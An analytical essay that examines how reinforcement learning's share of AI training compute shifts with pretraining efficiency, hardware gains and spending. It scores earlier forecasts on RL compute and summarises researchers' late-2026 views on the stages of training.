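RL's share also depends on pretraining, because a larger base model lowers the ratio of RL to pretraining compute unless RL grows as fast. While OpenAI kept building on GPT-4o, every increase in RL raised that ratio. By January 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining. Google, Anthropic and xAI had already gained a lot from scaling up pretraining.

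Pretraining is also becoming more efficient. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer FLOP, for roughly $500,000. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much compute, for about $4 million, and reports that it predicted text better than any open base model.

The compute saving depends on the test and the model used for comparison. Compared with V4 Pro, Magic needed 48 times less compute for the same result on private code, 45 times less on research papers and 127 times less on written-out mathematical reasoning. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it needed only 15 times less on mathematical reasoning. Magic also gives less weight to subjects such as local news, which matter less for the coding agents it wants to build. All these tests measure how well a model predicts text, so they don't show how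 much RL would improve it.

Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL takes 10, so RL's share is 9%. If pretraining becomes ten times as efficient, the developer can respond in several ways:

| Response | Pretraining | RL | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the same base model for less | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Spend as much as before on a better base model | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Move the savings into RL | 10 | 100 | 91% |

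In the simple logarithmic model, a one-off efficiency gain raises the whole pretraining curve without changing its slope, so the best division of a fixed budget stays the same. This favours the middle row. Magic itself plans to keep scaling. But a small company that only wants a good coding agent might choose the first or third row, and RL's share of its training compute could then exceed half without any change in how well RL works.

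Hardware can have a similar effect on GPU-hours. On a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA reports pretraining throughput of 1,648 trillion FLOP per second per GPU on its GB300 system, compared with 606 trillion in earlier results on the GB200. If pretraining and RL had each taken half the GPU-hours and only pretraining had sped up this much, RL's share would have risen to 73%, with no change in FLOP. RL also gets faster on new chips, so the actual shift would be smaller.

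### How have earlier forecasts done?

Most forecasts about RL compute concern companies that keep it secret, so only parts of them can be scored.

| Forecast | Made in | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: companies are working to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars | January 2025 | Plausible, but the data are private |
| Epoch AI: growth of tenfold every few months will soon have to slow | May 2025 | Almost certainly right |
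| Epoch AI: at that pace, RL matches the largest runs by about 2026 | May 2025 | Private for leading laboratories |
| Erdil and colleagues: laboratories will soon spend thousands of dollars per task | August 2025 | Right for some tasks, unknown for the average |
| Ord: cheap RL scaling is nearly over | October 2025 | Depends on private RL budgets |
| Nesov: growth in pretraining slows in 2027–2029 | 2025 | Not yet due |

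The spending Amodei forecasts looks affordable. An RL run costing $500 million would be about 5% of what Anthropic spent on compute between July and September 2026. But no leading company has published the cost of an RL run, and the largest disclosed cost for an open model, Xiaomi's $2.6 million, is about a fortieth of $100 million.

Public information is enough to check Epoch AI's prediction of a slowdown. If RL compute had kept growing tenfold every four months, it would have increased 100,000-fold between o3's release in April 2025 and December 2026. Even if o3's RL had used only $10^{23}$ FLOP, a single run would now need $10^{28}$. That run would cost about $56 billion at the price and middle RL utilisation used earlier, which is more than Anthropic's annualised compute spending.

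It is much less clear whether RL caught up with pretraining. xAI claimed RL "at pretraining scale" only two months after the forecast, and that may well be true in GPU-hours. The open models with public figures still used far fewer FLOP for RL than for pretraining. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, RL compute could be above or below pretraining compute.

Erdil and colleagues expected the average rollout on frontier tasks to grow from about 100,000 tokens to about 500,000 within a year. A year later, Xiaomi's average was only 110,000 to 150,000, though laboratories with more compute may have reached longer averages. Task prices have moved in the direction Erdil and colleagues predicted, at least for the most demanding software work.

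Ord's warning came just before a period of fast progress. According to invertedpassion, METR found that the pace of AI research and development at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, mostly because of Anthropic's own use of AI. Progress there hasn't slowed overall, but Ord's claim was about how much compute further gains from RL require. Anthropic could have kept progressing by improving its algorithms and pretraining, or by using much more compute for RL. Epoch AI thinks RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3, which would also have delayed the point at which further gains require much more compute.

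Nesov's forecasts start from the chips companies have ordered. He estimated that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would be large enough in 2026 to train a model with about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Companies seem to be using much less than that per model, since most of that year's Claude models took under $10^{26}$ FLOP. He also thought flagship models with tens of trillions of parameters were possible by the end of 2026, but the companies that might have built them don't publish parameter counts.

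### What researchers expected in late 2026

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Dwarkesh Patel (September 2026) interviewed John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra; and Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. Their views bear on RL's share of compute, although they talked mostly about what RL can do, not how much compute it takes.

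Millidge thinks people underestimate mid-training. In *我们距离RSI还有多远*, 张 reports his view that training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state after RL. This fits MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which improved more before RL than during it. If developers can get most of RL's benefit by imitating earlier reasoning, RL may remain a minority of each new model's training compute even while it produces the best examples to imitate.

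He also expects a base model to saturate if a developer trains it indefinitely, which is why companies eventually pretrain a new one. That would make RL's share rise and fall in cycles. O'Neill described how Cursor tests updates to its Composer model every five hours and releases those that help. In a system like that, RL compute keeps accumulating after release until a new base model replaces the old one.

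O'Neill thinks pretraining ran into diminishing returns, RL then provided a new source of progress, and RL's returns are now diminishing too. Continued progress, in his view, may take another discovery as big as RL. If he is right, the next large increase in compute could go to a stage other than pretraining or RL as developers now practise them.

Schulman put more weight on generalisation, which he finds hard to predict. Models trained on tasks with checkable answers have also improved on tasks without them, though nobody had a strong reason to expect this. If skills transfer widely, RL's share could fall because developers would need fewer separate tasks, or rise because each RL run would be more useful, giving them a reason to make it larger.

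Money may soon matter more than the factors above. Nesov calculates that the compute of the largest training systems grew about 14-fold every two years, while their cost grew about sixfold. At that rate, the largest system would cost about $150 billion in 2028 and $900 billion in 2030. If spending stopped growing, cheaper chips alone would increase compute only about 2.2-fold every two years, or 1.5-fold a year. A developer that split its compute equally between RL and pretraining could then double RL compute in a year only if pretraining compute did not grow.
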